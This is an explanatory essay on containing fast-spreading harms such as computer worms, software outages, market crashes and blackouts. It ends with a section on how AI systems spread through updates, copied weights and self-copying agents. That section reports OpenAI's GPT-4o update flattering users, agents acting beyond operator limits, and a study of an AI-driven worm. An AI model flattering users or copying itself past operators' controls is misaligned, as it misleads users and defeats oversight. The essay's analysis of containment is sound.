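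Delegated powers help when nobody can specify the event beforehand. On 11 September 2001 Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the US aviation authority's command centre, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The order was not part of any plan, but he could give it without waiting for the government to meet. A person with such powers can also make a very serious mistake, so it helps if the action can be easily reversed, like grounding aircraft, rather than permanent, like vaccinating 40 million people.

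A lack of money can also delay a response, as Bochner and colleagues found in their study of the 7-1-7 target. Since 2015, WHO has had a contingency fund that can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours. For livestock diseases, Australia's governments and farming industries have agreed in advance how to divide the cost of a response. Governments pay the full cost for diseases that threaten human health, and industry pays most of it for diseases that mainly affect its own profits. Farmers also receive compensation for animals that officials destroy, which removes one reason to hide an outbreak.

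Officials can also prepare smaller decisions, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. WHO's committee asked for an intermediate alert in January 2020 for this reason. When countries amended the health regulations in 2024, they instead added a level above the existing one, called a pandemic emergency. The new level may get more attention from governments in a crisis as obvious as March 2020, but it doesn't help a committee that is unsure whether to declare the first alert.

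On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test their most capable AI systems, according to The Vanguard USA. The practices define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions without instructions and get past limits set by the operator. They also urge operators to test their control measures before relying on them. Companies that adopt the definition have less to argue about during an incident, but they still need to decide who may shut a system down and on what evidence.

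## Slowing the spread to gain time

WHO raised a formal alarm about COVID-19 thirty days after first hearing of it, enough time for cases to double about seven times at the pace in Pekar and colleagues' simulations. If cases had taken twice as long to double, they would have doubled fewer than four times before the alarm, the same as if WHO had decided in fifteen days. Nobody knows how to make a committee decide ten times faster, but a simple limit on computers' connections could slow some computer worms by about that much. People can also set such a limit before they know what harm is coming.

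Limits on contact lengthen the doubling time. Staged release reduces how many people have a faulty product when someone notices the fault. Separation and diversity shrink the susceptible population, and barriers at entry delay the first case.

### Limiting contact

An ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while one infected with a worm tries as many new addresses as it can. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses*, a 2002 paper from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, proposed using this difference to slow worms automatically.

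*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses. Connections to those addresses go through at once. All others wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one address from it each second. In normal use the queue rarely holds more than a handful of connections, so users might notice a short delay at most. A fast worm fills the queue, and once 100 attempts are waiting, the throttle blocks all new connections. The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out.

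Moore and colleagues judged that throttles on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would still be exponential. At Code Red's published doubling time, a tenfold slowdown would stretch 11 hours of spread to almost five days. In the simulations of worm defences, it would extend the two-hour limit for a general block to 20 hours, enough time for people to study the worm and write the filter themselves. Williamson similarly argued for throttling as a way to hold a virus back until slower, more definite measures are ready.

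Blocking a machine once its queue is full can stop a worm as well as slow it. A worm that makes two attempts a second fills the queue in about 100 seconds, after making roughly 100 connections. Sellke and colleagues proved that a Code Red-like worm dies out if each infected machine makes fewer than 11,930 attempts, so this worm would die out almost immediately if every machine had a throttle. A worm could avoid being blocked by making only one new connection a second, but it would spread at a tenth of the simulated worm's speed. On a company network where most addresses belong to vulnerable machines, 100 connections could still do a lot of damage.

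Throttles worked badly when only some machines had them. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 machines, and without throttles it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines gave no protection. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it couldn't spread. A throttle controls what leaves a machine, not what enters it, so owners have little reason to install one, since it mainly protects other people.

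### Releasing a change in stages

A company that controls its own updates can release them in stages without persuading anyone to take part. It first gives a change to a small share of users. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20 percent of the requests it receives, but only 1 percent of all requests fail because the version gets just 5 percent of traffic. Software can compare error rates between these users and everyone else, and withdraw the new version if the rates differ too much.

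Suppose a service's ten million users all use it within six hours, and its engineers need six hours to notice a fault.

| Share of users given the change | Users who see a fault that affects everyone with the change | Users who see a fault that affects one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each stage of a gradual release has to last longer than it takes to detect a fault. Suppose a company has ten million users and takes six hours to notice a fault that affects all of them. Starting at 1 percent spares 9.9 million people, but only if that stage lasts at least six hours. If the company widens the release to 10 percent after two hours and to everyone after four, all ten million users have the fault by the time anyone notices it.

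The rare fault is harder to catch, because ten complaints in six hours are easy to miss. Likewise, giving the 1976 swine flu vaccine to a first stage of 400,000 people would have produced only about four extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which doctors could easily have put down to chance.

Google also warns that some defects appear only under heavy load, so a trial in the middle of the night can miss them. Strict limits on acceptable behaviour raise false alarms, and loose ones let bad releases through. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Even if that estimate is right, three-quarters of the incidents would still happen.

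Staged release works well when users can get the fault only from the supplier. If the released program can copy itself between users, a small first stage gains very little time. A worm that starts on 1 percent of vulnerable machines needs between six and seven doublings to reach half of them, which takes less than a minute at Slammer's published pace.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The change that took down Google's cloud services in June 2025 had not gone through the company's staged release process. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud product is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, includes Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

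On 29 May Google released new code for Service Control, one region at a time. The code would crash if it read a policy with certain blank fields, but no such policy existed during the rollout, so the faulty part never ran. Two weeks later, an automated update added a policy with those fields blank. Google's database copies quota policies to every region within seconds, because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control crashed in every region and kept crashing each time it restarted.

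| Time after the failure began | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They had identified the cause |
| About 25 minutes | A switch to turn off the faulty code was ready |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch had reached all regions, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in the last region, us-central1 |

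The developers had included the switch as a precaution. Without it, Google would have had to write and release a repair during the failure. But although engineers diagnosed the fault in ten minutes, that was far too slow to limit a change that spread in seconds. If Google had sent the policy to one region and waited ten minutes, its engineers could probably have found the fault while every other region kept working.

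Recovery took longer than the repair. According to Google's preliminary account in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), all regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 Pacific time, two hours after the incident began. In us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and engineers had to slow the restarts. The last affected product, a service for running AI models, recovered at 18:18.

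Google promised to roll out such data gradually in future, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showed the same weakness later that year. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released software in stages but sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Two such changes caused major failures less than three weeks apart.

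### Separation and diversity

Spare equipment protects a service only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the equipment it replaces. If two servers are each down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at the same time only 0.01 percent of the time. If they run the same program and read the same bad data, both are down for the full 1 percent. Google's regions were separate in most respects, but they shared the code and the policy that crashed them. Some customers ran their monitoring tools on Google Cloud, so they lost those tools at the same time as their service. Google's public status page also went down.

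One remedy is to keep systems separate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, avoids changing more than one zone of a region at once, so that a bad change leaves the other zones working. Cloudflare has split one of its main services into independent copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first. This is sensible for Cloudflare's business, but it means that changes are tested on free customers before they reach paying ones.

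Another remedy is to use more than one program for the same job. Cloudflare was replacing an old program with a new one when the second failure struck on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), the old program contained an error that had gone unnoticed for years, and the new one was written in a language that prevents that type of error. The failure affected only customers who were still on the old program and used a particular set of security rules. These customers accounted for 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare served. The company's separate network in China was also unaffected.

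Software diversity also slows a worm that picks addresses at random. If half of the vulnerable machines switch to software without the flaw, the worm has half as many machines to infect and takes twice as long to double, much as Code Red slowed down after owners installed the patch. But the other software will have its own flaws, so two equally flawed products may cause twice as many outbreaks, each half as large. The main gain is that a single flaw can't take down everything. An organisation that uses both products has to patch both, and an attacker who needs only one way in has two programs to try.

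Different products can also share parts, as the Microsoft products vulnerable to Slammer did, so a company that buys varied software may still have the same flaw in much of it.

### Barriers at entry

Border controls rarely keep everything out, so their value depends on how much time they gain. During an epidemic that is growing exponentially abroad, the gain is roughly:

```
delay = doubling time × log2(1 / share of infected arrivals still getting in)
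```

Stopping 90 percent of infected travellers gains 3.3 doubling times, or ten days if cases double every three days. Stopping 99 percent gains twenty days. In the models mentioned earlier, airport screening detected 34 to 54 percent of infected travellers, which would gain only two or three days. After any of these delays, the disease spreads inside the country as fast as it would have without the travel measures.

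Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by three to five days, because infected travellers had already reached other Chinese cities. The ban did more for other countries, where it reduced imported cases by almost 80 percent until mid-February. If cases grow exponentially and double every three to four days, that reduction would gain between a week and ten days. Even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect in their model unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half. A week's delay is useful if a government prepares hospitals and tests during it, which many governments did not do.

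Complete closure can work much better than partial closure, but few places can manage it. American Samoa quarantined ships' passengers during the 1918 influenza pandemic and recorded no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let passengers land from an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its population.

Barriers gain much more time against invasive species than against epidemics, because new species tend to arrive occasionally instead of in exponentially growing numbers. If an epidemic doubles every three days, stopping 85 percent of arrivals would delay it by about eight days. If a new mussel or shrimp arrives once a year on average, the same barrier extends the average wait to more than six years.

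Ships bound for the Great Lakes have had to flush their ballast tanks with sea water under rules that Canada introduced in 2006 and the United States in 2008. The salt kills many freshwater animals, and the flushing washes others out. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*, found that the rate of new invasions fell by about 85 percent after the rules took effect. Some recent arrivals may still be too rare for anyone to have found them, so the true fall could be smaller. The rules also came too late to keep out the zebra mussel, which had arrived two decades earlier.

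### Urgent repairs and slow faults

Slowing updates also delays the ones that people need urgently. If a company holds a repair for six hours at 1 percent of users and another six at 10 percent, most users wait twelve hours for it. At its published doubling time, Code Red would have infected about two-thirds of its eventual victims by then. Slowing updates delays useful features too. If a new feature would save each user a minute a day, a two-week trial on a small group means that almost all users miss out on 14 minutes of savings, however well the trial goes.

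Cloudflare built its fast route for settings partly to respond to attackers. The December failure happened while its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were releasing the main protective change in stages, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, so they used the fast route to turn the tool off. The new setting reached the whole network within a minute, automated alerts came two minutes later, and the engineers needed another 22 minutes to undo the damage.

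Turning off the testing tool wasn't urgent, since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". An emergency route is still worth keeping, but staff will use it for routine work if it is the easiest route. Turning something off can also be an untested change. The engineers followed an established procedure for switching off rules, but nobody had used it on a rule of that type before.

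Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now releases most changes to its settings gradually and withdraws them automatically if something breaks. But it acknowledges that an outage on 20 February 2026 began with a change that automated a manual task as part of the same safety programme.

Staging offers little protection against a fault that appears only after the release is finished. Google's faulty code was in every region for two weeks before anything triggered it. If Google had kept the code in one region for those two weeks, the bad policy would have crashed only that region. But a two-week first stage for every change would also delay every security fix by two weeks, and it would still have missed the error in Cloudflare's old program, which would have passed any test shorter than several years.

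## Automatic responses and their failures

Some harms, even when slowed, spread too fast for people to intervene. The Slammer worm struck on a weekend, and even if throttles had made it ten times slower, it would have infected 1 percent of its victims in about 13 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automated.

An automatic response is a protective action that a rule or program triggers without a human decision at that moment. People decide beforehand, when they choose the trigger and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

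### Recognising and blocking worms

A general block relies on a signature, a string of data that appears in the worm's messages and hardly anywhere else. Specialists used to take hours or days to produce one. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes EarlyBird, a program that produced signatures automatically. It monitored the traffic of about 5,000 computers at the University of California, San Diego. After a string had appeared three times, EarlyBird counted its senders and recipients, and when there were at least 30 of each, it reported a probable worm. It could turn the report into a filter within seconds, though the researchers had tried automatic blocking only on a small scale in their laboratory.

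In recorded traffic, EarlyBird found Slammer's signature within five seconds. Lowering the threshold to two senders and two recipients cut this to one second, but EarlyBird then reported about a hundred times as many signatures, most of them probably harmless.

Five seconds is too optimistic for a new worm. The recording also contained Blaster, which appeared seven months after Slammer, so thousands of machines were already sending out Slammer when the test began. In a new outbreak, at least 30 machines would have to be infected before EarlyBird could raise an alarm. At its published growth rate, Slammer would have taken about 42 seconds to spread from one machine to 30. It would have infected 1 percent of its eventual victims less than 40 seconds after that, and every other network would have had to receive and install the filter in that interval.

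Ordinary traffic can also look like a worm. EarlyBird flagged more than 2,000 standard phrases from email and web traffic, and popular files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network, which many computers send to many others. The researchers put the recurring false alarms on a list of exceptions, because blocking even part of the web's traffic could have been disastrous. Administrators had been able to block all traffic on the port Slammer used only because little else used it.

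An attacker could also set off the defence on purpose. Singh and colleagues give the example of someone who has an advance copy of a document and sends out a fake worm containing passages from it. EarlyBird might then block the document on the day of its release.

*Vigilante* (2005) describes a system that avoids most false alarms by checking each reported attack. A few computers act as detectors, running the vulnerable software while tracking all data that arrives from the network. They send an alert if that data is about to take control of the program. The alert contains the messages needed to repeat the attack. Any computer that receives it replays the messages in an isolated copy of the software, and ignores the alert if the attack fails. This check removes the need to trust the sender, and a false alert wastes only the time the check takes.

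In a test on five computers, the vulnerable machine had a verified alert 79 milliseconds after the Slammer worm first contacted a detector. The delay was 305 milliseconds for Blaster and about three seconds for Code Red. Writing a filter took another 24 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds, but a machine could suspend the vulnerable program until the filter was ready.

The researchers then simulated outbreaks in which one in every 1,000 susceptible machines was a detector. A worm that picks targets at random reaches an average of about 1,000 susceptible machines before it hits a detector. In the simulations, the alert then took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost every machine, and fewer than 5 percent of vulnerable machines were infected, even with a worm as fast as Slammer. But the researchers assumed that every vulnerable machine could receive and check alerts, which would have required owners everywhere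 to install the system before the outbreak.

### Quarantine with automatic release

Another way to tolerate false alarms is to keep the response to each one brief. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (2003), Zou, Gong and Towsley proposed blocking a computer's suspicious traffic as soon as it raised an alarm and releasing it shortly afterwards, even if no one had inspected it.

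Researchers simulated a worm like Slammer. An infected machine spread the worm for an average of five seconds before an alarm triggered a ten-second block. Infected machines were therefore blocked about two-thirds of the time, and the worm spread at a third of its normal speed. By their formula, it would take more than six minutes to infect half of the vulnerable machines, compared with a little over two minutes without the defence. It would still infect all of them eventually unless people used the extra time to clean or patch machines.

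Automatic release lets the worm keep spreading, whereas permanent blocks would have stopped it. An infected machine finds about 0.07 victims a second in this model, so in five seconds it would infect an average of 0.35 others, and the outbreak would die out. But the defence would be intolerable without automatic release, because each healthy machine also raised about two false alarms a day. With it, these blocked the machine's traffic for 20 seconds. If each block lasted until an administrator checked the machine four hours later, a healthy machine would be cut off for a quarter of the time.

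### Welchia and a faulty antivirus update

Some researchers have proposed fighting worms with other worms. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, cites a mathematical model in which a few thousand "predator" programs contain a worm like Code Red by finding infected machines and repairing them.

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that got into Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, removed Blaster if it was there, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. It was programmed to delete itself in 2004. But it searched for machines by sending test messages to huge numbers of addresses, and this traffic clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, among others.

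A repair worm has to find machines at least as fast as the worm it is meant to stop, so it tends to put a similar load on networks. It also installs patches without the consent of the machines' owners, who may have had good reasons to wait. Nobody can withdraw it if it goes wrong, because no central server controls its copies.

A company that controls its software can still set off a false alarm on many computers at once. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program misidentified svchost.exe, an essential file in every copy of Windows XP, as a virus. The program removed or isolated the file, and computers at hospitals, police departments and other organisations restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but many affected machines could no longer download a correction, and someone had to repair them by hand.

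### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Much of the early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, describes the investigation by the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. It says that one seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In those 13 minutes, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest.

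A falling price can cause further falls through stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, had an automatic safeguard called stop logic, which paused trading when such a chain of orders would have carried prices outside a set range. According to IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place.

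At 2:45:28, CME's stop logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices began to rebound at this pause, according to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to place the orders the market needed. CME was praising its own system, and prices might have turned at that moment anyway. But the recovery didn't depend on the large seller stopping, because that seller's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose.

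The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' own automatic safeguards paused their programs when prices moved too sharply. Each firm was sensibly limiting its own losses, but together these pauses removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded for a penny because the only offers left to buy them were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. Unlike the exchange's pause, which briefly stopped trades while keeping everyone in the market, the firms' pauses let trading continue with fewer buyers.

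Under a rule the SEC approved in June 2010, all American stock markets had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Price bands began replacing these halts in 2013. Exchanges now prevent trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, usually 5 percent either way for the largest companies, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

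The bands prevent trades at a penny, but they also disrupted trading on 24 August 2015, when they triggered more than 1,200 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. That became risky when trading in either could stop at any moment, so some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth.

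According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in May 2010 but might be too short after major news. On 6 May, traders mostly needed time to notice that prices had fallen too far. If a large bank had just failed, they would have needed more than five seconds to work out what its shares, or any other company's, were worth.

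### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers until the remaining supply can meet demand. This is called load shedding. It leaves some people without power so that the whole grid doesn't collapse.

Load shedding is designed for a shortage of power, but the Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind and Europe's most severe in more than 20 years.

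Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which affects voltage but delivers no usable energy. When one of these generators switches off, the voltage rises for those nearby. Protective devices disconnect generators above a certain voltage to prevent damage. On 28 April, each disconnection protected one generator but raised the voltage for the others, so the fault spread from plant to plant.

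| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect around Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
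| 12:33:23 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

The last entry comes from T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The three groups of generators supplied about 2,000 megawatts, about 6 percent of the 31,500 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation says the two countries lost.

Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. It may even have worsened the overvoltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded lines. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already said that its defences worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this type. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the panel, led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, also found that the defences activated and failed to stop the blackout.

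Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network. Generators were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440, Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so there was little margin for error. Many protective devices also had settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them manually. Operators had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Generators disconnected automatically, and operators didn't have time to connect the remaining reactors, which might have kept the generators running.

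The automatic disconnections at the border kept the failure from spreading further into Europe, apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of southern France. But more than 50 million people still lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Portugal needed about 12 hours to restore its supply, and Spain almost 16.

### When to act on an uncertain alarm

Whoever sets the trigger for an automatic response faces the same trade-off as an official deciding whether to wait for more evidence. Acting at once is worthwhile if the expected harm from waiting for a person to decide is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm.

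Suppose an alarm suggests that a worm has infected 10 of a company's 10,000 computers and that the number infected is doubling every minute. Cleaning an infected computer costs $500. Blocking the suspicious traffic would stop the worm, but would cost $20,000 in lost business if the alarm were false. Nine in ten alarms of this type have been false, so the expected false-alarm cost of blocking at once is $18,000.

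| Time until a person decides | Extra computers infected if the alarm is real | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | $500 |
| 3 minutes | 70 | $3,500 |
| 5 minutes | 310 | $15,500 |
| 6 minutes | 630 | $31,500 |
| 7 minutes | 1,270 | $63,500 |

The company should wait if someone can reliably check the alarm within five minutes, but block the traffic automatically if the check takes six. The first minute of waiting costs $500 on average, and the sixth costs $16,000. If the check takes only one minute, automatic blocking is worthwhile only when the alarm is at least 80 percent likely to be real, but if it takes seven minutes, a 3 percent chance is enough.

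Automatic blocking is harder to justify when real attacks are rare. If a detector raises one alarm a day and a real worm arrives once a year, only about one alarm in 365 is real. Blocking the real worm would then have to prevent more than $7 million of harm to justify a year of false alarms at $20,000 each, but even a worm that infected all 10,000 computers would cost only $5 million to clean up. The company would do better to leave the automatic block off until it had a more accurate detector or a cheaper response.

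### Conditions for safe automation

The rule favours automation when the signal is clear, because an alarm that is very likely to be real justifies even a fairly disruptive response. Vigilante makes its signal clear by repeating the attack before acting on an alert. The signal also has to identify the right problem. In Spain and Portugal the frequency really was falling, but disconnecting customers couldn't fix the overvoltage that caused it.

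Mistakes are easier to tolerate when an action is cheap and reversible. If a false alarm in the example cost $200 instead of $20,000, blocking at once would be worthwhile even if a person could decide within a minute. Connecting a shunt reactor is a better candidate for automation than disconnecting a generator, since operators can switch the reactor off again if the voltage falls too low. The expert panel recommended updating the grid's automatic defences to deal with fast changes in voltage. Reversal also has to remain possible after the action. McAfee could correct its update within hours, but not on computers that the update had cut off from the network.

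Someone with the necessary authority has to approve an automatic response beforehand, or the time saved by automatic detection is lost while people seek permission. CME could pause trading in five-second steps because the pause was already part of its system. Welchia's author had no authority over the computers the worm changed, and their owners had no chance to test the patch or refuse it. Approval should also include checking that devices are set as agreed. Many of the devices protecting Spanish generators were not set as agreed.

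The response also has to cover nearly every route by which the harm can spread. In simulations of worm defences, a fast worm got through even small gaps in the internet providers' filters. The E-mini pause likewise couldn't protect shares on other exchanges. But with wider coverage, a false alarm does more damage, as it did to McAfee's customers. Singh and colleagues suggested slowing suspicious traffic at first and blocking it only if the number of senders and recipients keeps rising. If the alarm is false, that number will probably stop rising, and the system can lift the limit after briefly delaying some legitimate traffic.

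## How AI systems spread through updates, copied weights and self-propagating agents

AI systems can spread in forms that a company can withdraw, like McAfee's faulty update, or in forms that nobody can, like the Welchia worm. When a company changes a model that it runs on its own servers, the change reaches every user. People can also copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and run the copies themselves. Finally, an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, can copy itself to other machines.

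| Route | What limits the speed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Central update | How quickly the company releases the change | The company, for all users at once |
| Copied weights | Download time and interest in the model | Each owner of a copy |
| Self-propagation | How quickly each copy gets into another machine | Whoever controls the machines and networks it uses |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

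In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. The new version flattered users by praising almost any idea, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), except the date of the public statement, which comes from VentureBeat (2025).

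| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first statement, late at night |

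OpenAI doesn't say when the first complaint arrived, but its staff were reading user feedback over that weekend. They took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem, and about two more to remove it completely. On Sunday night they made a quick change to the system prompt, the text a company gives its model before each conversation, which reduced the flattery while engineers prepared the full rollback.

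CrowdStrike withdrew its update in only 78 minutes, but a crashed computer is easy to notice. A person who receives a flattering answer may think it is a good one. OpenAI had also expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had little reason to look for a difference.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, as in the first stage of a staged release, and they seemed to like it. Flattery tends to improve a model's results on such a test, so a larger trial that measured the same thing would probably have given the same answer. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery.

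Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the model's good scores and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the behaviour contradicted the company's published rules for its models, which have a section against flattery. OpenAI had both this rule and the testers' warning before it released the update to the public, but it had no test that could block the release on those grounds.

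The cause was also hard to see in advance because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The company promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the model scores well.

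The flattery didn't pass from one user to another, so once the release was complete, taking twice as long to respond would have led to only about twice as many bad conversations. But a rollback changes only future answers, so it couldn't undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice, such as leaving a job.

### Copied weights

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and was then the largest model whose weights had been published. The files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

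Nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download Kimi K3 half an hour before its release, and more than 4,000 people marked it as a favourite in the 30 minutes after. Hugging Face's chief executive called this the fastest growth of any release on the site, according to 李 (2026) in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*. Favourites show interest in the model but not how many people downloaded it.

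People downloaded DeepSeek's R1 about 3 million times in its first week and had made 550 modified versions of it, according to a post on Hugging Face. The next table shows downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from The ATOM Project's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*.

| Days after release | Total downloads | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4 million | 57,000 |
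| 14 | 0.8 million | 57,000 |
| 30 | 2.7 million | 119,000 |
| 60 | 6.5 million | 127,000 |
| 90 | 10 million | 117,000 |

The first week's total comes to about 40 downloads a minute. Daily downloads then roughly doubled and levelled off. If OpenAI had discovered a serious danger after 30 days and Hugging Face had removed the files, that would have prevented almost three-quarters of the model's downloads from the site in the first 90 days. But people would already have downloaded it 2.7 million times, and anyone with a complete copy could have shared it elsewhere.

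These counts exaggerate the number of copies. Any web request for a model's files can register as a download, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* treats the figures as very noisy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page, for example, lists 5.35 million downloads, apparently for a single month. That model has 1.1 trillion parameters, so there can't be millions of people with the hardware to run it. But whether there are ten thousand copies or a million hardly matters for a recall, because a single surviving copy can be used to replace all the others.

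Some people download a model so that nobody can withdraw it. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5* quotes the head of an American start-up who urged others to download Kimi K3 for this reason. This is reasonable, because someone who runs their own copy doesn't receive an unwanted update like GPT-4o's and can keep private data on their own machines. In July 2026 about 50 companies supported a letter asking the US government not to place sweeping restrictions on open-weight models, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The companies argued that open weights help innovation and security research.

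The same independence also makes faults harder to repair. If Moonshot AI finds a fault in Kimi K3, it can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to decide to install it. Owners of machines infected with Code Red patched them at a rate of about 1.5 percent a day, even though they had good reason to. An owner who finds a fault useful, for instance because the model will help with a crime, has no reason to install the corrected version.

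Even with the files, running a large model like Kimi K3 takes a server with several powerful processors, so Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which rent out computing power, all supported the model from its first day. If Kimi K3 turned out to be dangerous, governments could ask such providers to stop running it, which would quickly cut off many users. The worm simulations suggest that this approach has limits, because a fast worm still got through despite filtering by the 100 largest internet providers. An organisation with its own servers could likewise keep running the model.

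A thief who copies a company's weights has even less reason to cooperate. A stolen model has no public download count, and the company may not know that anyone has taken it. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours at one gigabit a second, while spies in Mandiant's investigations go unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

### Agents that copy themselves

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a freely available language model could drive a computer worm. They built the worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and simulated household devices. They had given every machine at least one security weakness. Many of the weaknesses differed from machine to machine, and the worm had no advance information about them. The researchers withheld the details that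 would help someone else build the worm.

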